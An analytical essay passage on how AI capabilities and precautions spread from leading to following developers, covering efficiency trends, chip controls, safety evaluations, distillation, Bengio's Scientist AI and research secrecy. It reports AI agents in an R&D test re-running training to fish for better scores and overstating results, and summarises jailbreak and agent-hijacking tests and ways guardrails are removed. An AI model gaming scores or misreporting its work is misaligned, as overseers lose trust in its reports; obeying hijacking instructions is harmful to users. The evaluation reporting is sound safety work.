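Followers also benefit from a general fall in the cost of training. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) analyses how this affects leaders and followers. Chips deliver more operations per dollar each year, and better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported that it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

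In their model, performance depends on how much a developer spends on computing and on how efficiently it turns that money into performance. Rising efficiency has two effects:

- **The access effect.** A given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it.
- **The performance effect.** A given budget buys more performance, so developers that were already ahead can go further.

If everyone has the same access to the improvements, the biggest spenders keep their lead and still discover new capabilities first, while older capabilities spread to everyone else. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders may extend their lead by spending more or by keeping their best algorithms private. The lead shrinks if performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, where accuracy passed 99% long ago and further progress hardly matters.

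If a model needs a certain level of ability to guide somebody through making a biological weapon, a follower whose model reaches that level is dangerous even if the leader's newest model is far better. The performance effect keeps the leader ahead, but the access effect lets one follower after another reach that level. The leader's advantage then protects people only to the extent that its better models can defend them.

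The speed of the access effect follows from a short calculation. Ho et al. (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If a training run needs C operations today, the same result will need C ÷ 6^t operations after t years. For a run of 10^26 operations, that gives:

| Time | Operations needed for the same result |
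|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 |
| After one year | About 1.7 × 10^25 |
| After two years | About 2.8 × 10^24 |

After two years, a developer can therefore match the result with a thirty-sixth of the computing. By then, a leader still using 10^26 operations can do what would originally have taken 3.6 × 10^27. The calculation covers only improvements in algorithms, so cheaper chips would reduce the dollar cost further. It also assumes that the follower learns of the improvements as they happen, which depends on how much leaders publish and how many of their staff change jobs.

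By the same formula, a developer with half the leader's computing would match today's result in under five months, one with a tenth in about fifteen months, and one with a hundredth in about thirty-one. Real followers have been faster. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 and scored 148.2, and the margins of error overlap. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10^24 operations for Kimi and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, though it labels the second figure speculative. If both are right, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5's score in under six months with less than a tenth of the operations. A sixfold yearly gain would have cut the operations needed by a factor of only about 2.3 in that time.

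Moonshot may have made up the difference through distillation, better algorithms of its own, or tuning its model to the tests. OpenAI may also have used more operations than it needed. One pair of models is too little evidence to show which explanation is right, but the comparison suggests that a large computing advantage gives a shorter lead than the general trend in efficiency implies.

### Do scarce chips slow the followers?

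American export controls limit Chinese developers' purchases of Nvidia's best chips, and Huawei's are a poor substitute. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. In the longer study behind their article, Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

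Epoch AI has also examined Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images, which show four buildings with dense cooling equipment on their roofs. The researchers used the type, size and number of the cooling units to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and so how much electricity the computers inside could use. They worked out which chips were probably there from Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and installation. Three of the buildings appeared to be running, with about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

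Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. In a broad search of China's main data-centre regions, Cottier and Bye found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

But 7% of the largest data centre in the world is still a lot of computing power. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision that developers often use for training. If a developer had all of Horinger to itself and achieved 40% of that peak speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 36 days. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, it would take about 80 days. A year later, with algorithms six times as efficient, the same result would take six days at the central estimate. These figures are idealised, because Huawei's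 chips may be harder to use together in one large run and the site has other customers.

A shortage of chips therefore does little to stop a determined company from repeating one large training run. It does more to limit everything around that run, especially the hundreds of experiments needed to find a good recipe and the computing needed to serve millions of users. It also makes overtaking the leader much harder. The shortage limits only developers that can't get the best chips. An American company with enough money can buy them, whatever its attitude to safety.

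### Can AI do the rebuilding?

Research skill is the other main limit on how quickly a follower can rebuild a result. If a model could rediscover a private method by itself, the follower would need far fewer talented people. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether a model could do this, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the results.

The test measured whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published but the agents had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

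Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Sol's figure was 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared results after similar running times. Even that small gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The models' reports overstated their results, so a follower relying on these agents would have needed skilled people to check everything.

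Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in their training data, which made their task closer to replication than to discovery. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 began to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments, as a human team might. Neither matched the original paper, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the full text. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out both remain bottlenecks, which fits the evidence that researchers' tacit knowledge is worth paying for.

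The test used a single paper, and the agents worked without human help, whereas a real follower would have its own researchers work with them. Progress has been very fast, and Owen and Bye believe that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. If later models succeed, followers will need much smaller teams to rebuild private results. Leaders will have the same help, or better, with finding the next result, so the followers might never overtake them.

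## Does the care travel with the capability?

Precautions are harder to pass on than capabilities, because many of them are things a developer's staff do, such as testing a model before release, watching for misuse, guarding the weights and sometimes deciding not to launch. A rival can match the model without doing any of this.

Anthropic did a good deal of such work when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025) recounts that the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help relatively ordinary people make biological weapons. Anthropic tightened the security around the weights, made the model refuse questions about such weapons, and added defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). It counted more than 100 security controls.

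Adler, who had led similar tests at OpenAI, expected other developers to match the model soon, because Anthropic had no secret technique. He did not expect all of them to take the same care, since a company that delays a release for more testing may fall behind one that doesn't. He thought even Anthropic appeared to have loosened its security commitments shortly before it would have failed to meet them.

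Getting every relevant developer to use safe practices is a separate task from finding them. Adler calls the first task "the adoption problem", and the law has done little about it so far. California and the European Union now require frontier developers to disclose how they manage risks, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) observes that governments have mostly enforced transparency rather than prescribing particular safeguards.

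A developer that sells access to a model can update its filters, see how people use the model, cut off a customer or shut the whole system down. Zhang points out that the developer can do none of this once people have downloaded the model's weights. Those people can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

A careful developer can still test for this before release. OpenAI tested gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. The larger version scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on questions about practical laboratory work in biology. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, and released the model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot already performed about as well, so the added risk was probably small.

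### Which precautions do rivals have a reason to copy?

Some precautions carry a high safety tax, while others make the product better, which gives rivals a reason to copy them.

| Precaution | Where it operates | What a rival gains by adopting it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | In the weights | More useful answers |
| Resistance to hijacking | Mostly in the weights | Agents that businesses can trust |
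| Refusing openly criminal requests | In the weights | Fewer scandals, at the cost of few sales |
| Refusing borderline requests | In the weights and in filters | Little, and some legitimate customers leave |
| Misuse filters and monitoring | On the developer's servers | Little, and filters block some innocent requests |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | In the organisation | Little, and the release comes later |
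| Protecting the weights | In the organisation | A lot if it sells access, nothing if it gives the weights away |
| Holding a model back | In the organisation | Nothing, and it loses the sales |

Hijacking an AI agent endangers the customers who use it. An agent that handles someone's email may open a message with hidden instructions to send the attacker a password, and few businesses will want an agent that follows such instructions.

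A developer loses hardly any customers by refusing openly criminal requests. But if its model won't write a working attack on a web browser, the developer turns away security teams, who need such attacks to test their own systems.

If commercial value decides which precautions spread, a follower's model should resist hijacking and refuse crude abuse, but help with borderline requests and have few filters. Independent tests from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of whether that is true.

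### What the tests found

Early in 2025 the technology company Cisco tested AI models with a program that automatically tried to jailbreak them, using 50 prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. SecurityWeek reports that the program succeeded every time against DeepSeek's model.

CAISI ran a broader comparison that September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 sets of tests. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports, so the results don't reflect the effect of any filters on DeepSeek's own service.

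| Test | DeepSeek | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco: harmful requests with automatic jailbreaking | 100% | 26% for OpenAI's o1, 36–96% for the rest |
| CAISI: openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak | 94% | 8% |
| CAISI: requests for phishing, malware and the like with public jailbreaks | 95–100% | 5–12% |
| CAISI: hijacked agent tries to send out login codes | 37% | 4% |

Across all the hijacking tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as those built on American frontier models. So in 2025 DeepSeek lagged even on a precaution that customers should want. In Cisco's tests, attacks on at least one other model succeeded 96% of the time, so weak safeguards were not unique to DeepSeek.

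CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and its results suited the department, whose secretary responded by declaring that "American AI dominates". But CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, found a similar weakness. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* quotes the institute on a Chinese reasoning model from 2025 whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it.

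A more recent Chinese model did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes four kinds of test:

- CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.
- CAISI hid hijacking instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. The best of 31 public attacks never worked on GLM-5.2. When a program searched for new attacks, the model held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.
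- CAISI gave the model ten tasks that involved turning a known browser flaw into a working attack, without any openly malicious framing. It never refused.
- On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones.

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking and refused crude abuse, but it helped with work that could serve either attack or defence. This is close to what we would expect based on commercial value. Ten tasks is a small sample, though. A model that refused a quarter of such dual-use tasks would still refuse none of the ten about 6% of the time.

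The comparison also favours the American models in one respect. CAISI tested them with their developers' filters on, as the public gets them, but tested GLM-5.2 without any added filters. Part of the gap may therefore come from the filters rather than from how the developers trained their models. The comparison is still fair for judging whether care spreads, because people who download GLM-5.2 don't get filters with it.

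CAISI's report also contains a hint about Z.ai's habits. The company published its own scores for coding but none for cyberattack skills, hijacking or safeguards, though it may have tested these privately.

Later that month UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model attempted every attack despite its safeguards. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the simulated company network it attacked had no active defenders. The leading American models got further, but the agencies had switched off those models' filters to measure their full ability, so the results compare the models' skill, not their safeguards. Moonshot has since released K3's weights, according to TechInformed.

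AISI had already warned that today's frontier cyber capabilities may soon be "accessible without the same safeguards" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Open vs closed gaps; Kimi K3; Demis’ big policy plan*). The tests support that warning quite well for cyberattacks, but they cover only a few models. A former American diplomat complains in Just Security that US government testing of Chinese models has been "slow and sporadic". He writes that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, and that the results then stayed inside the government for months.

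### Does distillation strip out safeguards?

When Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude, it said that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American companies put in place. This must be true of filters and monitoring, because they stay on Anthropic's servers.

A student model can learn to refuse from examples, but whether it does depends on which examples its developer keeps. A rival that wants coding skill will send coding tasks to the careful developer's model and discard the useless answers, including refusals. The student may then see thousands of good programs and hardly any refusals.

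Distillation can also teach a model restraint if its developer wants that. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to use these alternatives to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. So a follower may well copy the restraint its government demands while ignoring the kind a foreign competitor values.

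Anthropic's report gave no test results for any distilled model. Anthropic had tested DeepSeek's model in early 2025 and, according to Adler, found that it had few if any guardrails against helping with biological weapons, though it was not yet very capable in that area. Adler adds that Anthropic has an obvious incentive to say so. The tests by Cisco and CAISI are consistent with Anthropic's finding.

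None of this shows that distillation was the cause. A developer that spent little on safeguards would produce a poorly guarded model whether or not it had trained on another model's answers. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheaper training methods, including distillation, might have weakened its safeguards, but its test did not separate the effects of each method. GLM-5.2 does not fit well with Anthropic's claim, because it refuses most openly malicious requests even though Anthropic later accused the model's developer of distillation too.

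To test this properly, researchers would train two copies of the same base model, one on a stronger model's answers and one on human answers of similar quality, and then compare their refusals. Until someone publishes such a test, Anthropic's claim is a fair description of several downloadable models but only weakly explains how they became that way.

### Precautions that did spread

Training on human feedback is the clearest counterexample. Companies copied it to make their chatbots more useful, and it also gave them all a way to train refusals. Z.ai must have done some training of this general kind, since a model that had only learned to predict text would not reliably refuse malicious requests.

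Resistance to hijacking may be spreading in the same way. CAISI found DeepSeek's models very easy to hijack in 2025 and GLM-5.2 fairly hard to hijack in 2026. These were different tests of different companies' models, so they don't establish a trend. But businesses now use agents for real work and have good reason to insist that they resist hijacking.

Safeguards in the weights also spread with every copy. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss gets its refusals and keeps them unless they take the trouble to remove them. This helps with careless users but does nothing against a determined criminal. CAISI's 2025 comparison included gpt-oss among its American models, so open weights need not mean weak refusals, though NIST's announcement gives no separate jailbreak score for it.

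In each of these cases the follower got the precaution along with something it wanted anyway. Some researchers hope to go further and design AI whose safety comes from the way it works, so that anyone who copies the method copies the safety too.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has proposed the best-known design of this kind, called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that would explain the world and predict what happens in it without pursuing any goals.

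Bengio thinks today's training gives models goals that nobody chose. They first learn to imitate people, who want to survive, and then to earn rewards, which can teach them to cheat or to seek power. A Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but with a different aim. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained how the training would work:

1. **Labelling the data.** Most of the text goes in as a record that somebody said something, whether or not it is true. A much smaller part, such as proofs that a computer has checked, goes in as fact.
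2. **Explaining it.** The system looks for the facts that would best explain everything it has seen. If many people say that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they share a false belief.
3. **Answering questions.** Users ask about facts, and the system gives a probability instead of repeating what a person would say.

The system should not commit itself to one explanation. It gives each theory a weight, which is higher if the theory is simple and fits the data, and averages their predictions:

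P(answer) = sum over all theories of P(answer if the theory is true) × P(theory given the data)

This matters most when the system acts as a guardrail, checking what another AI is about to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent tries to run a program that arrived by email. The Scientist AI estimates a 90% chance that the program is routine maintenance, in which case the chance of harm is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is a disguised attack, in which case the chance of harm is 30%. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. If the limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the program. A system that used only the most likely explanation would have put the risk at 0.1% and let it run.

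Training must also ignore the effects of the system's predictions. If the system were rewarded for being right in future, it might learn to give false answers that made the world easier to predict. Bengio would therefore judge it only on how well it explains existing data.

In July 2026 LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, published a mathematical argument for the safety of such a predictor. It announced the argument in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

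### Could others turn it into an agent?

One objection is that a good predictor is most of what an agent needs. Somebody could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, report what happened and ask again. Bengio and colleagues raised this themselves in 2025, warning that bad actors might do it for military or economic purposes and that people could lose control of the resulting agent. They proposed to prevent this with guardrails built from the Scientist AI, security around the system, and laws. Security and laws are not part of the predictor, so a less careful developer that copied the design would not get them.

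By 2026 Bengio had a more ambitious answer. Companies want agents, so he plans to build a safe one from the predictor himself. The same neural network would propose actions and estimate their harm. If the two parts were trained separately, the agent might learn to find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as harmless. Bengio would train them together to prevent this. He believes he can show that such a system has an astronomically small chance of achieving a difficult and harmful goal of its own accord.

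Bengio expects a Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size, and perhaps to reason better. If he is right, a rival that is merely in a hurry would have little reason to choose a less safe design. Governments could also require safe designs more easily if companies did not have to give up performance to use them.

The guarantee holds only for a model trained from scratch by Bengio's method. A rival could save a great deal of money by adapting an existing model instead, but would lose the guarantee. Bengio thinks the adapted version would probably be safe enough, at least as a guardrail.

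Bengio accepts that the guardrail does not work against somebody who means harm. The software around the network gets an estimate of the probability of harm from it and compares that estimate with a limit, so a person who controls the software can raise the limit or skip the check. He told 80,000 Hours that such a person "could just remove the guardrail". His mathematical guarantee covers only what the AI does of its own accord, not what people do with it.

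Bengio drew this distinction before he proposed Scientist AI. His essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* separated the problem of controlling AI from that of coordinating the people who build it, and argued that solving the first would leave the second. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than humans losing control of it by accident, partly because he thinks he has found a way to prevent the accident. He wants a treaty that commits countries to build advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate others. Fortune (2026) reports that LawZero has appointed a heavyweight board because Bengio worries that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

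Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as on paper, and Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that they also worry it may arrive too late to matter. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for more. Bengio put the cost of a full-scale model in the billions. A large company or a group of governments would have to pay for one before less careful developers had a working example to copy.

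## Can a careful developer keep its methods secret?

The obvious way to keep research from less careful developers is to stop publishing it. Several organisations have done this, but it may do more to keep the research from critics and regulators than from rivals.

### Organisations that publish less

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, studied the theory of how to make a very capable AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. It adopted a strict secrecy policy early. In a post by its director, Nate Soares, MIRI (2018) announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

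Soares did not think he could tell in advance which insights about safety would also make AI more capable, and he illustrated the problem with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so that users know how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI could safely publish an insight of that kind. Probability theory alone does not let a computer recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to discovering the methods that do. An insight about alignment might resemble either one, and it could take years to find out which.

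The policy was also meant to help MIRI's staff think. Some had been avoiding lines of thought because they were not yet sure the results would be safe to share. They reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. MIRI expected secrecy to make recruitment harder, reduce scientific feedback and prevent donors from seeing what they were funding, but it still expected faster progress overall. At the end of 2020 it announced that the research had largely failed. Because MIRI had described the work only in outline, other researchers could learn little from the failure.

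Anthropic decides what to publish according to the purpose of the research. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company generally does not publish work aimed at making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. It does regularly publish safety research, including what it calls "alignment capabilities", new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. It acknowledges that these methods, which include RLHF, are often economically valuable. The policy therefore allows it to publish the kind of safety research that has already given competitors a better product, whereas MIRI would have kept such a result private until someone made the case for releasing it.

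Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is more secretive than either. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024 to build a single product, a safe superintelligence. On its website, quoted in Fortune (2025), the company promised to develop capabilities as quickly as it could while keeping safety ahead of them. By August 2026 it had raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), but its first model was still only a rumour. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) observed that SSI had published no research in two years, and that its website had long held little more than a mission statement and job openings. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether SSI's safety work was ahead of its capabilities, or whether it had methods worth copying.

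### Should research on how models work stay private?

Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, is a hard case because many people consider it among the most promising kinds of safety work. In 2023 Soares argued that researchers should stop publishing it once they understand AI systems well enough to make them significantly more capable. For example, someone who could see why a model fails at a task might also see how to train a better model.

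Soares did not think the field was close to that point. He wanted it to grow, and he accepted that secrecy would hinder growth. But he expected interpretability researchers to stumble on serious capability improvements before they learned enough to prevent a catastrophe, so they would eventually have to keep their work private. He thought it much more urgent to make research aimed directly at capabilities private. To reduce the harm from secrecy, he proposed a network of researchers from different organisations who would share results and promise not to use them to advance the frontier.

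The weak point of this plan is its timing. Researchers would have to recognise a dangerous insight before they published it, and Soares stressed in 2018 how hard it is to predict where an insight will lead. By the time they recognised one, the field would also have trained many people in the open, some of whom would work for companies that had made no promise of secrecy. Members of the network would also take what they knew with them when they changed jobs.

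### The case for telling people what models can do

In the same year, Paul Christiano argued for sharing more, but he meant a different kind of information. He ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team tested models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent organisation METR. He encouraged the team to publish its tests, results and observations about what AI agents could and could not do. He was also willing to include small improvements in agent design where these were hard to separate from the results.

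Christiano's main reason was that people prepare badly for abilities they underestimate. A developer that thinks its model is weak will not spend much on guarding it, and a government is unlikely to act until it sees what AI can do. The people building the models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else. He also thought that those most eager to speed up AI were already held back by shortages of chips and trained researchers, so making more people enthusiastic would have a limited effect.

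Christiano also argued that a later slowdown would offset some of the acceleration. As with RLHF, he expected that putting off easy improvements would make progress more abrupt later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later. He valued a day of preparation later, when people would have more powerful systems to study, at roughly two days now. On these figures, the half day gained later is worth as much as the day lost now. But he considered any later slowdown from zero to 0.9 days plausible, so the gain for each day lost could be worth anywhere from nothing to 1.8 days.

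His overall guess, which he called wild, was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were five to ten times as large as the harm from the acceleration. That supports publishing test results and some agent designs, but it gives much less support for publishing a training method, which helps people who build models more than it informs anyone else.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, asked other specialists about a similar question in 2023. She wanted to pay researchers to better measure the abilities of language models, and expected that this would speed up AI to some degree. She worried about the "unilateralist's curse": when many people can each take a risky step alone, whoever is most over-optimistic about it tends to take it. Suppose ten groups have the same dangerous result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish.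 If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Cotra therefore surveyed 47 relatively senior people who worked full-time on reducing extreme risks from AI. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive about the funding, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. Even if everyone who didn't reply had been opposed, supporters would still have made up 53% of the 47. Oliver Habryka, who had blamed RLHF for speeding up the race, leaned positive. Soares had no idea, because he feared that tests would create a false sense of security and saw no workable plan for responding when they revealed a danger.

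The result is good evidence that Cotra was not acting against her colleagues' views, but weaker evidence that they were right. She chose the respondents herself, and a critic pointed out that she had a lot of influence over funding in their field and that the survey was not anonymous. Eleven of the 30 also described their first reaction as torn. The respondents were judging whether to fund measurements, a narrower question than whether a developer should publish everything it knows about its own models.

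### METR's redacted report

Developers sometimes can't share what a model can do without also sharing how they work. In autumn 2026 METR tried to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The information Anthropic provided included figures on its training runs, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to a list from METR quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

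The public could read METR's conclusions but not most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and used it to remove that evidence. Anthropic said it was taking out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say when a finding depended on redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz regretted that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning whatever might stop research from accelerating further, but he accepted them as a condition of getting a report at all.

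Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If a careful developer has found out how to double its pace, a detailed account could help a less careful one do the same. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material would be dangerous in a rival's hands. Rivals can also still read the most encouraging finding, that using AI for research works, in the published conclusion.

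An earlier Anthropic report gave the public less information than it gave METR, an outside evaluator. In August 2026 the company publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR had read, gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold. People who read only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this.

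Showing everything to one trusted outsider is therefore much better than showing it to nobody. This was already established practice by then, since METR (2026) had reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 that February. But everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR has to keep the company's trust if it wants to be invited back.

A committee of the British Parliament has tried to get the unredacted report. On 4 December 2026 Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide it. White (2026) accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Concern about rivals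 is hard to justify as a reason to refuse him, because a committee can read a document without publishing it. Each additional reader makes a leak slightly more likely, but that risk is much smaller than the risk from publication.

### Who secrecy keeps out

Secrecy often works better against overseers than against determined competitors. During the Second World War the American government hid the atomic bomb project from most of Congress, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. The Soviet Union had spies inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and its first bomb closely followed an American design. A legislator or an academic today has no spies and can't hire engineers away with large salaries.

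In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues make the best general case for sharing less. They argue that indiscriminate openness favours the developers who take the fewest precautions. If fewer groups know how to build the most powerful systems, those groups should also feel less pressure to hurry. And because publication can't be undone, a developer has good reason to wait when the effects are unclear.

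But Wasil and colleagues say the benefit of secrecy depends on the leading developers being responsible. If they aren't, secrecy concentrates power in a few companies that nobody else understands well enough to restrain. A developer that calls itself careful hasn't shown that it is, and the less it publishes, the harder it is for anyone to check.

Developers have options between full publication and complete secrecy. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a review board should assess the risks of each release, and that developers could store findings in private, time-stamped repositories. A time stamp could later prove who had a result first, so scientists would have one less reason to publish early. Developers could also share a result only with safety researchers or other trusted outsiders.

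### Safety methods that stay inside

Habitual secrecy can also deprive other developers of methods that would make their models safer. Suppose that in the earlier example, with one developer at a 1% risk of catastrophe and four at 10%, the careful one finds a method that halves the risk for anyone who uses it. If it keeps the method to itself, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls only from 35.0% to 34.7%. If all five use it, the chance falls to 19.0%. Even if publishing the method also helped another less careful developer enter the race, at a risk of 5%, the chance would be 23.0%. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that rivals adopt the method, but it illustrates how much risk can remain when a developer keeps a good precaution secret.

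Developers have commercial reasons to keep safety research secret. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that business customers value reliable models, so a developer may not want to reveal what makes its own model reliable. If a company discovers a precaution that it considers too expensive to use, publishing it may lead people to ask why the company isn't using it. And a paper that reveals a danger without offering a remedy is bad publicity.

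Current and former employees give mixed accounts of how much safety research the companies publish. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of the work relevant to extinction risks was published, though he thought he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler met resistance to such papers when he worked at OpenAI. Two Anthropic researchers described a policy of favouring publication while weighing each paper's value against the effort of writing it.

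These are a handful of anecdotes, and *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that innocent reasons probably explain most of the missing papers. Good papers take a long time to write, and much safety work is routine engineering. Some of it should stay private, such as the details of a jailbreak that still works. The evidence from the self-driving car industry is firmer. A 2025 interview study found that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

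One possible benefit of withholding safety methods is that less careful companies would have to build their own safety teams, and might understand the methods better as a result. But they would only have to do this if customers or regulators demanded safety from them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, gives developers a way to share such information without publishing it. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to tell one another about threats, weaknesses and worrying new capabilities. From what is public, the agreement does not appear to cover methods for dealing with them. It also applies only to members, and the developers people worry about most tend not to be among them.

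### The routes that stay open

If a developer stops publishing, its methods can still spread in other ways. Its researchers can change jobs, its customers can collect its models' answers, and other teams can find the same result themselves.

Another invented example shows how much the remaining routes matter. Suppose a rival would need three months on average to learn a method from a paper, and twelve months by each of the three other routes. Suppose the routes also work independently, and each route's chance of success stays the same from month to month. The monthly rates then add up, and the average wait is one divided by their sum. With all four routes open, the average wait is 1 ÷ (1/3 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/12), or about 1.7 months.

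| Routes still open | Average wait |
|---|---|
| All four | 1.7 months |
| Job changes, distillation and replication | 4 months |
| Distillation and replication | 6 months |
| Replication only | 12 months |

Ending publication more than doubles the wait, but adds only about 2.3 months. Also stopping job changes adds two months, and then stopping distillation adds another six, because only one slow route is left. A developer gets most of the benefit of secrecy only if it closes nearly every route, which is very hard for a company that sells its models and employs thousands of people in California. Strict rules may also push out researchers who want to publish, which would spread methods faster through job changes.

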